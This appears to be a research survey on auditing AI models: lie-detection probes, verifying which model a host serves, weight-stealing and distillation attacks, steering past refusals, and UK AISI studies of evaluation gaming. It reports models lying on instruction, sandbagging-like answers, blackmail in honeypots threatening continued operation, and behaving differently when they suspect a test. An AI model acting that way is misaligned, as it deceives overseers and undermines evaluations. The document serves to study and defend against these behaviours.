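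### Falsified answers

The second study examined a developer who cheats by reporting the model's output for a different input. For example, an auditor might ask how a loan model treats a certain applicant, whom the model rejects. The developer could then find a similar applicant whom the model approves and report that result instead. The study used substitutes that always reversed the prediction but resembled the original input and left the model about equally confident.

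They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

With predictions alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the probe's size or number of queries, because a yes or no contains nothing that ties it to a particular input. On average, adding the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Average AUROC with full access was therefore about 0.69, but this includes probes with only one query per model, which did little better than chance. The first layer probably helps because it keeps details of the input that later layers have lost.

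Cheating was much easier to detect when the researchers chose the nearest input with the opposite prediction and ignored confidence. The model was barely confident in the substitute answers, and the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection.

It is hard to know how far either study applies to frontier models. The classifiers took five numbers as input and had three small hidden layers. Each probe was trained on about a thousand models of the same design, and no auditor has that many frontier models.

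### Lies in language models

The third study used four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model usually got that statement right under neutral prompts. The probe's input included the user's message and the reply, but not the system prompt. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

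| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also one late layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also five earlier layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Access to one late layer helped more than a thirtyfold increase in data. Probes scored 0.92 with that layer and 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Adding the five earlier layers raised the score by less than 0.02. More computing power also helped little. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035, and ordinary logistic regression did about as well as the neural networks.

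How well extra transcripts made up for missing access varied a lot between models. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with the late layer scored 0.98, while 3,000 without it scored 0.88. For Gemma, both scored 0.93. For Mistral, the 3,000 transcripts without the layer did better, scoring 0.88 against 0.85. A regulator who set the required access by testing one model could easily get it wrong for another.

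The comparison is also unfair to the text-only auditor, because its probe received only a compressed count of the words in each message. In one transcript, Llama followed an instruction to lie and replied that Bishkek was a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. Bishkek is a city, which an auditor could look up but couldn't learn from a word count. An auditor with a capable language model and an encyclopedia would probably do much better than 0.86 on these statements without seeing activations. Inside access should keep more of its value when the auditor can't look up the answer, such as when a model denies having an ability.

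The probes were much worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lie. With all the layers and 3,000 transcripts, AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to an average of 0.67. In one test, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question about a subject such as biological weapons. The model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. This is close to sandbagging, which safety auditors particularly want to detect. Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than guessing, though Qwen's scored 0.74. Without the hidden layers, Llama's and Mistral's probes did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.56.

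Training on more transcripts of the familiar kind of lie made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse, on average, at detecting other kinds. They may have learned to detect when a model is following an instruction to lie, which is less useful when a model lies for some other reason. This suggests that auditors need examples of many kinds of lie more than thousands of examples of one kind.

### What an interface could offer

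The late layer was useful even after the researchers averaged its activations over the whole reply and reduced them to 256 numbers. At two bytes each, these take up about half a kilobyte per reply, compared with 1.3 megabytes per token for all the layers of Llama 70B. Running all of the roughly 20,800 transcripts through the four models took 2.4 GPU-hours. A developer that finds it impractical to return full activations could give auditors these reduced ones at almost no cost.

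However, the right layer depends on the audit. The first layer helped expose falsified answers, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders revealed a model's hidden objective from one layer but not from a later one. Goyal and colleagues always added layers from the output inwards, so they never tested a middle layer alone. Ember's larger dictionary read such a layer, layer 50 of 80. An auditor should therefore be free to choose the layer, even if the host allows only one at a time.

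Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies negotiate over access, data and compute together. This is sensible for a fairness audit, where a company that refuses to show activations could offer more queries instead. It would not work for detecting the falsified answers, because no number of queries raised detection above chance when the probe used only predictions.

The simulated auditors also could not choose a new question based on the last answer, steer the model or read its training data, as a real auditor could, so the study can't show how much those options help.

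### Is it the right model?

Knowing how much data or computing power a given level of access can replace is useful only if the host returns true data. An outsider needs to know that the numbers came from the named model, run on the input they sent, and that customers use the same model.

Substitution is a problem among resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Eleven endpoints failed a check that identifies a model from its characteristic replies, and three more differed substantially from the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. A failed check suggests substitution but doesn't prove it, and an endpoint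 that passes may run a different model later. Resellers can save money by using a cheaper model. A developer that hosts its own interface has less reason to do that, but it might want to show auditors a better-behaved model.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024), an early approach, tests whether replies from a service come from the same distribution as replies from a reference copy of the model. The paper released a million sample replies for this purpose.

 

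*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that tests of this kind are easy to defeat. When a provider sent only 20 per cent of requests to a compressed version of the model, with less precise weights, the statistical test did no better than chance. Classifiers trained to tell the two versions' text apart were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A provider can also recognise likely test questions and send only those to the genuine model. An auditing interface makes this trivial, because every request through it comes from an auditor.

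*API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual replies that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. Legitimate changes to a service's settings tend to shift all the replies together, while substituting another model for some queries leaves a few replies that stand out. The method detects low rates of substitution with few queries.

Numbers from inside the model are stronger evidence than text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning by requesting a single token with its log-probabilities, at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. This method can show that a model has changed since the last check, but it can't identify the model. *DiFR* (2025) measured how much output verification requires. Detecting 4-bit compression took up to 300 tokens using the text, but only 2 using compact fingerprints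 of the activations. The tester needs a trusted copy of the model to compute the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have no such copy of a closed model.

The probe in the falsified-answer study did not need a copy of the model under test because it had learned from other models how inputs and activations fit together. As Goyal and colleagues argue, faking many layers of activations is probably harder than flipping one answer. But a developer could instead run the auditor's question through a safer model and return that model's real activations. These would fit both the question and the answer, so they would pass a consistency check.

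### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography lets an auditor check a closed model without having a copy. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, and in practice no other weights will match it. For each query, the developer then returns the output with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Under the definition in *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), the auditor's software accepts the proof only if weights that match the commitment produce that output from that input when run in the declared architecture.

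This would expose a developer that answered with weights other than those it had committed to. It doesn't show that the committed weights are any good, and the attack in the paper's title uses computationally trivial ones. It also doesn't show that customers get the same model, unless their replies come with proofs against the same commitment. An interface would also have to prove that the activations it returns come from the run being audited. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs, which might make this easier, but its design hides the activations from auditors.

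Full proofs are expensive. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites a figure for the most efficient full system of 71 to 93 times the time a normal server takes to process the prompt. A developer could afford this for a few thousand audit queries, but hardly for every customer. Cheaper systems give something up:

- *Sable* (2026) needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than an older system, zkLLM, partly because of faster hardware, but it doesn't yet hide the weights.
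- *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to all of a run's activations in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens selected ones, whereas zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama 2 7B. This is closer to what an interface needs. But it assumes that different models' activations are distinguishable, and each proof reveals some of the weights.
- Song's own system proves only a random sample of the computation. If a provider skips half the work, each sampled piece has an even chance of exposing it, so the chance that 105 samples all miss is 0.5¹⁰⁵, or about 2.5 × 10⁻³². But at the default settings, a provider that cheats on slightly less than half the work can pass every time. Lowering that threshold to a tenth makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

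Sampling could still help connect an audit to the deployed product. An auditor could pose as an ordinary customer, collect replies, and then ask for proofs of a few. The developer would not know in advance which replies it would have to prove.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware requires much less extra computing power. Some processors can create an enclave, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The chip also signs an attestation, a report that identifies the software running inside, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. Cai and colleagues found that running a small Llama model this way reduced the model's output speed by less than 3 per cent while it handled 64 requests at once.

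*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a closed model in which Google couldn't see the evaluators' questions and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on its own cloud, and outside evaluators, including Singapore's AI safety institute, loaded their private test questions. Each side could check the enclave's attestation before sending anything, and code ran only if both approved it. The evaluators received summary scores.

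Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to prepare the model for them. An auditor could in principle run a probe in the same kind of enclave and take away only the result. But because both sides must approve the code, the developer could veto the auditor's methods.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in whoever controls the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract a signing key, forge attestations, and run GPU work outside any enclave while still passing Nvidia's checks. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope and expect the data centre's operator to prevent them. This offers an auditor little protection against a developer that owns the data centre, as Google did in the Gemini pilot,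 so an auditor who wants that protection should ask for the machine to be housed elsewhere.

Even a genuine attestation covers only what is inside the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed audit results in a public registry so that users can verify that they are using the model that passed. For this to work, the developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves too. The enclave in the Gemini pilot existed only for the test, and none of the steps verified that its weights matched the ones Google used to serve customers.

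## What exposed internals give away: model copying and weakened safeguards

Hosts and developers cite two main risks when they keep a model's internals closed. Outsiders might use the data to copy the model or use steering to weaken its safeguards. A measure that prevents one often does nothing to prevent the other.

### One layer for under $20

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models through the company's API for less than $20. Before 2024, most researchers thought it impractical to copy a commercial language model's exact weights this way.

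The attack exploits patterns that a model's last layer creates in its output scores. This layer turns the final activations into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and there are far more tokens than activations. In LLaMA 65B, for example, 8,192 activations produce 32,000 scores, so the scores can't all vary independently. In a toy model with two activations and three tokens, the third score might always be the sum of the first two, as in (2, 1, 3) for one prompt and (0, 4, 4) for another. An attacker who sees this pattern can infer that the layer computes the three scores from only two numbers, and can learn something about how it combines them. In a real model, similar patterns reveal the layer's width and, up to an unknown transformation, its weights.

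| OpenAI model | Width of the last layer | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiment in advance and confirmed that all five widths were right. The researchers then deleted the data.

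Nobody can run a model with only its last layer. In LLaMA 65B, that layer has about 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the layer they had copied. But the width gives a rival a clue to the model's total size, which developers often keep secret.

An interpretability interface could reveal much more about a model than output scores do. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work showing that gradients are enough to copy a small two-layer network almost exactly. None of the methods in that work scales to commercial language models, but a developer has good reason to study what gradients and raw activations reveal before offering them to the public.

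### What researchers lost

The attack was cheapest when it combined two API options. One returned log-probabilities for the most likely tokens, and the other, logit bias, let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers warned the affected companies in December 2023. Their blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says Google changed its API after the standard 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of the two options together, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

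Some OpenAI customers noticed the change before they knew the reason. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reported that logit bias still influenced the model's choice of token but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. This user had relied on logit bias to restrict the short list of log-probabilities to certain tokens. An auditor could have done the same to compare a model's probabilities for "approve", "reject" and "refer", even if "refer" was normally too unlikely to make the list. A user in another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, found that the list had grown from 5 tokens to 20, which partly made up for the loss.

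OpenAI had already removed a different option in 2023, which returned log-probabilities for text the user supplied. Researchers can still see the probability the model assigns to its own reply, but not to a sentence they choose. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) needed scores for chosen text to test whether irrelevant information affects an AI agent's choice of action. On closed models, the researchers had to use a weaker yes-or-no test, which they ran on 120 cases with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The other closed services they tried either rejected requests for log-probabilities or returned nothing usable. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes a related method as mostly limited to open-weight models for the same reason.

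Access has narrowed further since then. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return up to 20 log-probabilities per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most 5, and only in some configurations. Claude has never returned any, and Google stopped returning them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Documented limits can be misleading. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a maximum of 20 for both OpenAI and Google, but that doesn't mean every model supports it.

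The 2024 attack does not explain these later restrictions well, because limiting the combination with logit bias had already dealt with most of the problem. The companies have said little about their reasons.

If providers withhold log-probabilities, outsiders lose one cheap way to check whether a model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues used log-probabilities to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in services running open-weight models. Checking one endpoint hourly for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for a method that compares the text of replies. But they also surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, and only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities. Two of the providers they asked about suspected changes said they could not share details.

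Hsiao found a substitute for log-probabilities when a model is used to grade text. The model writes an argument for each possible verdict, then gives a confidence score from 0 to 100. On recent GPT models, these scores performed better than log-probabilities on questions where human raters tended to disagree. This may be good enough for grading summaries, but it is much less useful to an auditor who suspects that a model's output misrepresents the information it has, because the score is also part of that output.

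### Distillation

A rival can also copy a model's abilities without knowing any of its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller versions, but they object when competitors do it without permission. In 2026, they gave unauthorized distillation as a main reason for hiding their models' written reasoning.

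Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind its answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. OpenAI reported a similar campaign against its own models that July. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the operation, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot but published no technical evidence.

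OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that a model's reasoning can contain information missing from the final answer and can help others reproduce the model's abilities. Developers argue that a copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. They also have a commercial motive to prevent copying. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, a US think tank that treats such copying as a national security threat, points out that helping a competitor costs a developer more than it earns from the extra API use.

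It is less clear that hiding the reasoning works. OpenAI has made its models' reasoning harder to extract. In its own automated tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). The article also describes an internal study in which models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries. The advantage persisted after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. However, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that training on data easily available from current APIs, followed by reinforcement learning,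 could improve a model's reasoning as much as training on the full hidden reasoning did.

These results may differ because OpenAI measured cybersecurity and the other team measured reasoning more generally. If Javaheri and colleagues are right about most abilities, hiding the reasoning deprives auditors of evidence while giving developers little protection. CNAS notes that measuring how much distillation has helped Chinese developers would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

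Developers have publicly said much more about reasoning than about log-probabilities or activations, but the same argument applies to all three. Suppose a model assigns "Paris" a probability of 70 per cent, "Lyon" 20 per cent and "Nice" 10 per cent. A single reply gives the copier one city name, while the log-probabilities give all three figures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* explains that developers who distil with permission sometimes train the new model on the original's probabilities or activations. An interface that returned these to any paying customer could therefore help a rival copy the model.

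The argument is much weaker when only a few auditors have access, because distillation takes a lot of data. The largest lie-detection audit that Goyal and colleagues simulated used 3,000 transcripts per model, while the three Chinese companies allegedly collected more than 5,000 times as many exchanges. A developer could give an auditor enough data for such a test without giving away much of the model's ability.

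### Steering past refusals

Researchers have found that steering can weaken refusals in open-weight models, even with features that look harmless. Removing features with alarming labels, as Goodfire did on Ember, is therefore not enough to make steering safe. The host would also have to test what each remaining feature does, both alone and with others, because users can combine them. A dictionary of 16,384 features, which is at the small end of the usual range, has about 134 million pairs, and each pair can behave differently at different strengths.

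Removing features therefore takes a lot away from auditors and still leaves a determined attacker with thousands of other features to try. Checking the steered model's text is more promising, because it can catch a harmful answer regardless of which feature produced it.

A steering service adds less danger when the model's weights are already public. Anyone can download a small open-weight model and weaken its refusals, so a hosted interface mainly adds convenience. Hosting also has a safety advantage over a download, since the host can monitor users and cut them off. The service adds more danger with very large open-weight models, because few people can run them without it, so Goodfire's stricter rule for these models on Silico makes sense.

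Offering steering adds a real risk when the model is closed. Customers can try to get around its refusals with clever wording, but they can't change its activations, and the developer can block wordings it recognises. A public steering service would give attackers a second route to abilities that exist nowhere else. Anthropic's scam-email experiment demonstrated this risk in practice. Terms of use like those of the company's Beta Steering API don't stop people who are willing to break them.

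This is a good reason not to sell the public unrestricted steering of the strongest closed models, but a weaker reason to refuse auditors, since a developer can choose them, supervise them and control what happens to the harmful text.

### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | Protection against copying | Protection against harmful steering | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Good for a few vetted users, poor for a mass market | Deter misuse and make it traceable | The developer knows who is testing and can prepare |
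| Rate limits | Slow it down, if the host can link a user's accounts | Little, since one harmful answer may be enough | Fewer repetitions and larger errors |
| Read-only access | Little, because copying only requires reading | Complete | No way to test whether a feature causes a behaviour |
| Output filters | Some, if they blur scores or rewrite reasoning | Catch harmful text that they recognise | Blurred evidence, and no view of the worst behaviour |
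| Secure rooms | Strong, because the data stays inside | Strong, because the harmful text stays inside | Travel, delay and close supervision |

Identity checks work badly at scale. When Anthropic banned accounts, the networks behind them opened new ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said were the routes fraudsters exploited most often. Independent researchers also use the first two routes, so they face the stricter checks too.

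Rate limits have a similar weakness. Finding the width of a gpt-3.5-turbo model took up to 40 million queries. At 10,000 queries a day, one account would need about 11 years, but 4,000 accounts would need one day. Carlini and colleagues add that a limit on logit-bias queries would require the host to track queries across all its users, which creates privacy risks. The accounts that Anthropic banned had averaged about 670 exchanges each. A limit low enough to stop them would also stop an auditor who, without log-probabilities, needs 2,500 answers to estimate a single probability. Query limits therefore hinder auditors more when the host also hides log-probabilities.

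Developers also look for suspicious patterns in queries instead of counting them. According to Anthropic, the signs of distillation include huge volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of abilities. A thorough audit can look much the same, with thousands of variations on one question and repeated requests for the model to explain itself. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every distillation method it lists also has harmless uses, which makes detection difficult. Auditors therefore need an agreement that exempts them from automatic bans, or they could lose access halfway through a study.

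Read-only access fully protects against harmful steering if the interface has no way to write to the activations. But it does little to prevent distillation, so a developer worried about both risks would also have to limit how much data the auditor can take away.

Output filters cover several measures. If a filter blocks harmful text, the host can avoid confusion by reporting whether the filter or the model refused. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the scores, which hinders copying but makes the scores less useful to everyone. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) investigates rewriting a model's reasoning so that rivals learn less from training on it. For an auditor, this may be worse than receiving no reasoning at all, because the auditor could mistake the rewritten version for the original.

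Secure rooms offer the strongest protection while letting auditors do almost anything. An auditor can steer the model, read its raw activations and see its worst answers, because none of this material leaves the building. But few auditors can afford to work this way for long, and the developer controls the equipment and can watch what they do. A remote version could keep the activations and harmful text on a server and return only summary results, as Google's enclave pilot did with Gemini. Auditors wouldn't have to travel, but one who can't read the answers might miss a fault that the summary wasn't designed to measure.

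For a closed model, the most useful arrangement for auditors would be strict identity checks, generous query limits and permission to steer, with the raw data kept on the developer's premises or on a secure server. The public could still have log-probabilities without logit bias. Withholding logit bias makes the last layer much harder to copy, and log-probabilities still allow cheap monitoring. Developers would have to accept some added risk of distillation.

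## Open-weight release as a route to auditing

When a developer publishes a model's weights, auditors no longer have to negotiate over which internals they may see or how many questions they may ask. Anyone with enough hardware can study the model in private for as long as they like. But the developer permanently gives up control over how people use it.

### What a download allows

A feature interface shows an auditor only the features in its host's dictionary. An auditor with the weights can read any layer, compute gradients, or train an SAE on text chosen to resemble a suspected fault. NDIF allows much of this remotely, but only on the models it hosts. An auditor with a private copy can also fine-tune it to check for suppressed abilities.

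A downloaded model also stays the same. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) repeated a large experiment about two months after first running it. The five open-weight models they ran on their own hardware gave exactly the same results. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accessed through an API, gave identical results across five repeats. However, these correlated at only 0.925 with the results from two months earlier, because the hosted service had changed. GPT-4o's results varied even between repeats. An auditor whose finding is challenged can rerun the test on downloaded weights, or let the critic do it.

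The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that an open-weight model can run privately, without sending data back to the provider, and that the provider can't change or withdraw it. So the provider can't learn an auditor's questions and prepare the model for them, or cut off an auditor who publishes embarrassing findings.

Open weights give everyone else the same freedom. People who run their own copy of a model can strip out its safeguards, and nobody can ban them the way a host can ban an account. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model seemed fairly resistant to jailbreak prompts, but CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards regardless of that resistance. Some attackers wouldn't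 need to, since GLM-5.2's safeguards already allowed it to help develop software exploits.

Developers can't take weights back once they release them, so an audit is most useful beforehand. But the weights are private before release, so an outside auditor needs the developer's permission, just as with a closed model. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes UK AISI as planning to run its usual comparison on Moonshot's Kimi K3 once the weights were public. Tests at that stage can still warn users.

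### Evaluation gaming in very large models

Some behaviour that matters to auditors seems to appear only in very large models. In early 2026, Read and colleagues at UK AISI studied how open-weight models behave when they suspect a test. A model shows evaluation awareness if it recognises that it is being tested, and evaluation gaming if it behaves differently as a result. The team used honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test, for example, a model faces a threat to its goals or continued operation and can respond with blackmail.

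GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, showed signs of gaming. Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion, mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly a quarter of its blackmail runs, but it was about as likely to blackmail in those runs as in the others. The team did not find the same phenomenon in smaller models, so an auditor who could only afford to run a small one would have missed it.

The comparison for K2.5 is only a correlation, and causal experiments reviewed in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) have given mixed results. Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness causes K2.5 to refuse more requests on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements of awareness into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on their benchmark answers. If awareness raises K2.5's refusals but barely affects its blackmail, an auditor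 can't correct all of the model's safety scores by the same amount. Newer open-weight models also mention tests more often, according to a summary of Aranguri and Bloom's work in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*.

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, which an auditor who reads only their text would miss. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveyed on scenarios of this kind. Some of them may not have noticed the test. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reviews another experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on documents about how evaluations work. Those models then scored as safer without ever saying they suspected a test.

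Anthropic had tried to get around the problem by steering Claude away from evaluation awareness and watching whether it behaved worse. UK AISI repeated the method on GLM-5. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news report, describes the procedure:

1. Take a pair of contrasting texts, one about an evaluation and one about real deployment, and subtract the activations for one from the activations for the other. The result is a steering vector.
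2. Add the vector at every layer while GLM-5 works through the blackmail scenario.
3. Check on tests of mathematics and tool use that steering hasn't broken the model.
4. Repeat with control vectors from unrelated pairs, such as a book on the top shelf and a book on the bottom shelf.

The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector meant to suppress awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led GLM-5 to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf often produced outputs that described the scenario as a test and contained no blackmail. So if a model misbehaves after its evaluation awareness is suppressed, the cause may be the disturbance from steering rather than the loss of awareness.

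Anthropic's own controls had looked better. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) in which one awareness vector moderately increased Claude's misbehaviour, while random vectors had much smaller effects. The difference may be because vectors taken from real sentences disturb a model more than random ones do, or because GLM-5 is easier to disturb than Claude. UK AISI's team still thought Anthropic had probably found real gaming. Outsiders could question the method only because they had an open-weight model large enough to test it on, and they still can't run the bookshelf control on Claude.

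### The hardware and the people

UK AISI built vLLM-Lens, a free tool for this work, after finding that existing tools were too slow or couldn't spread the largest models across several machines. It is a plug-in for vLLM, so it uses the same batching that makes commercial servers fast. Because it tracks which tokens in a batch belong to which request, it can save activations for one request while steering another.

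In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, vLLM-Lens recorded one layer's activations 8 to 45 times as fast as three alternatives, including the version of NNsight available at the time. It was about 20 per cent slower than vLLM without any recording. The test ran on the computing cluster its developers had tuned it for, so its advantage may be smaller elsewhere, and an early version of an NNsight update matched its speed on a single GPU. NNsight is more flexible, because vLLM-Lens so far reads and changes only the running total that passes from layer to layer.

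Once someone has loaded the model and trained the probes, running them takes little compute. With vLLM-Lens, testing three lie-detection probes on 371 examples took less than six minutes on GLM-5, which needed 20 GPUs, or about two GPU-hours in total. Kimi K2.5 needed 16 GPUs and took less time.

Building new tools for such a model takes more resources. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected the activations to train an SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model from Moonshot. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train an SAE for a smaller model, but Goodfire wanted 3 billion for this one. The activations for a single layer took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens a second, and ten of them finished in six hours.

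That comes to 480 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. A university with one eight-GPU machine could do it in two and a half days. The cost of computing for this step therefore doesn't exclude many institutions, but the engineering might. Goodfire had to modify the server to copy activations out without slowing the model down, and to work out which activation belonged to which token after the server had split up long documents and mixed them with others. It estimated that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week, which would cost about $40,000 at the assumed price. An auditor who then wants to examine a different layer has to collect the data again.

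Even at Meta, Chlenski and colleagues lacked the hardware to run the company's own 70-billion-parameter Llama models, so they used hosted copies. They therefore couldn't examine the models' internals, although the weights were public.

Access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee a well-designed audit either. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audits open-weight models by steering them towards personality traits. It covers only two fairly small models, and it acknowledges that it did not compare its steering vectors with random ones of the same strength. Given the bookshelf result, it is hard to know how much of the change in behaviour came from the traits themselves.

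### Can an open model explain a closed one?

Auditors who can't access a closed model's weights sometimes study an open model as a surrogate. Golechha, Black and Bloom at UK AISI used open models because they had neither Claude's weights nor the details of its training. Anthropic had found that models which learn to cheat on coding tasks also become misaligned on unrelated ones. The open models learned to cheat consistently, but they became badly misaligned on only some of the tests. Without access to Claude, the team couldn't tell whether the difference from Anthropic's results came from the models or the training.

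Chlenski and colleagues directly measured how well one model can stand in for another. Their main task was BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a true-or-false question. If a model gives "true" a probability of 90 per cent and "false" 10 per cent, its log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. Deleting one sentence from the passage might change the probabilities to 60 and 40 per cent, which lowers the log-odds to ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The difference, 1.79, is the sentence's attribution, which measures how strongly it supported "true".

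An auditor can calculate both figures from an API that returns log-probabilities. The figures also depend on the model's internals, because the log-odds equal z · v, where z is the model's final activations and v is a fixed direction that separates "true" from "false". Comparing two models' log-odds therefore compares their activations along the one direction that determines the answer.

The team tested eleven models: four from Qwen, four from Llama, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They say they left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because neither returned log-probabilities. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of variation in one model's figures that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The table gives the median across pairs on BoolQ.

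| What the researchers compared | Access needed | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answers | Log-probabilities | 0.72 |
| Attributions of sentences | Log-probabilities | 0.45 |
| Attributions of single words | Log-probabilities | 0.17 |
| Attention to each sentence | Both models' weights | 0.90 |
| How far deleting a sentence moves the final activations | Both models' weights | 0.84 |
| How closely that movement lines up with v | Both models' weights | 0.20 |
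| One model's attention and another's attributions | The first model's weights | 0.002 |

Models agreed on answers much more than on which parts of the text supported them. They agreed on answers partly because both models were often right. Among questions that had the same correct answer and that both models got right, r² for the log-odds fell to about 0.2, while r² for the attributions was slightly above 0.5. Random variation between runs explains almost none of the disagreement over attributions, since even the noisiest pair of models could have reached an r² of 0.91.

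A similar attention pattern in an open model provides almost no evidence of why a closed model gave its answer, because two models can attend to the same sentences and draw different conclusions from them. Activation movement was more useful. Among sentences from the passage, the amount of movement in an open model explained about 43 per cent of the variation in how much a sentence mattered to another model, but not which answer the sentence favoured.

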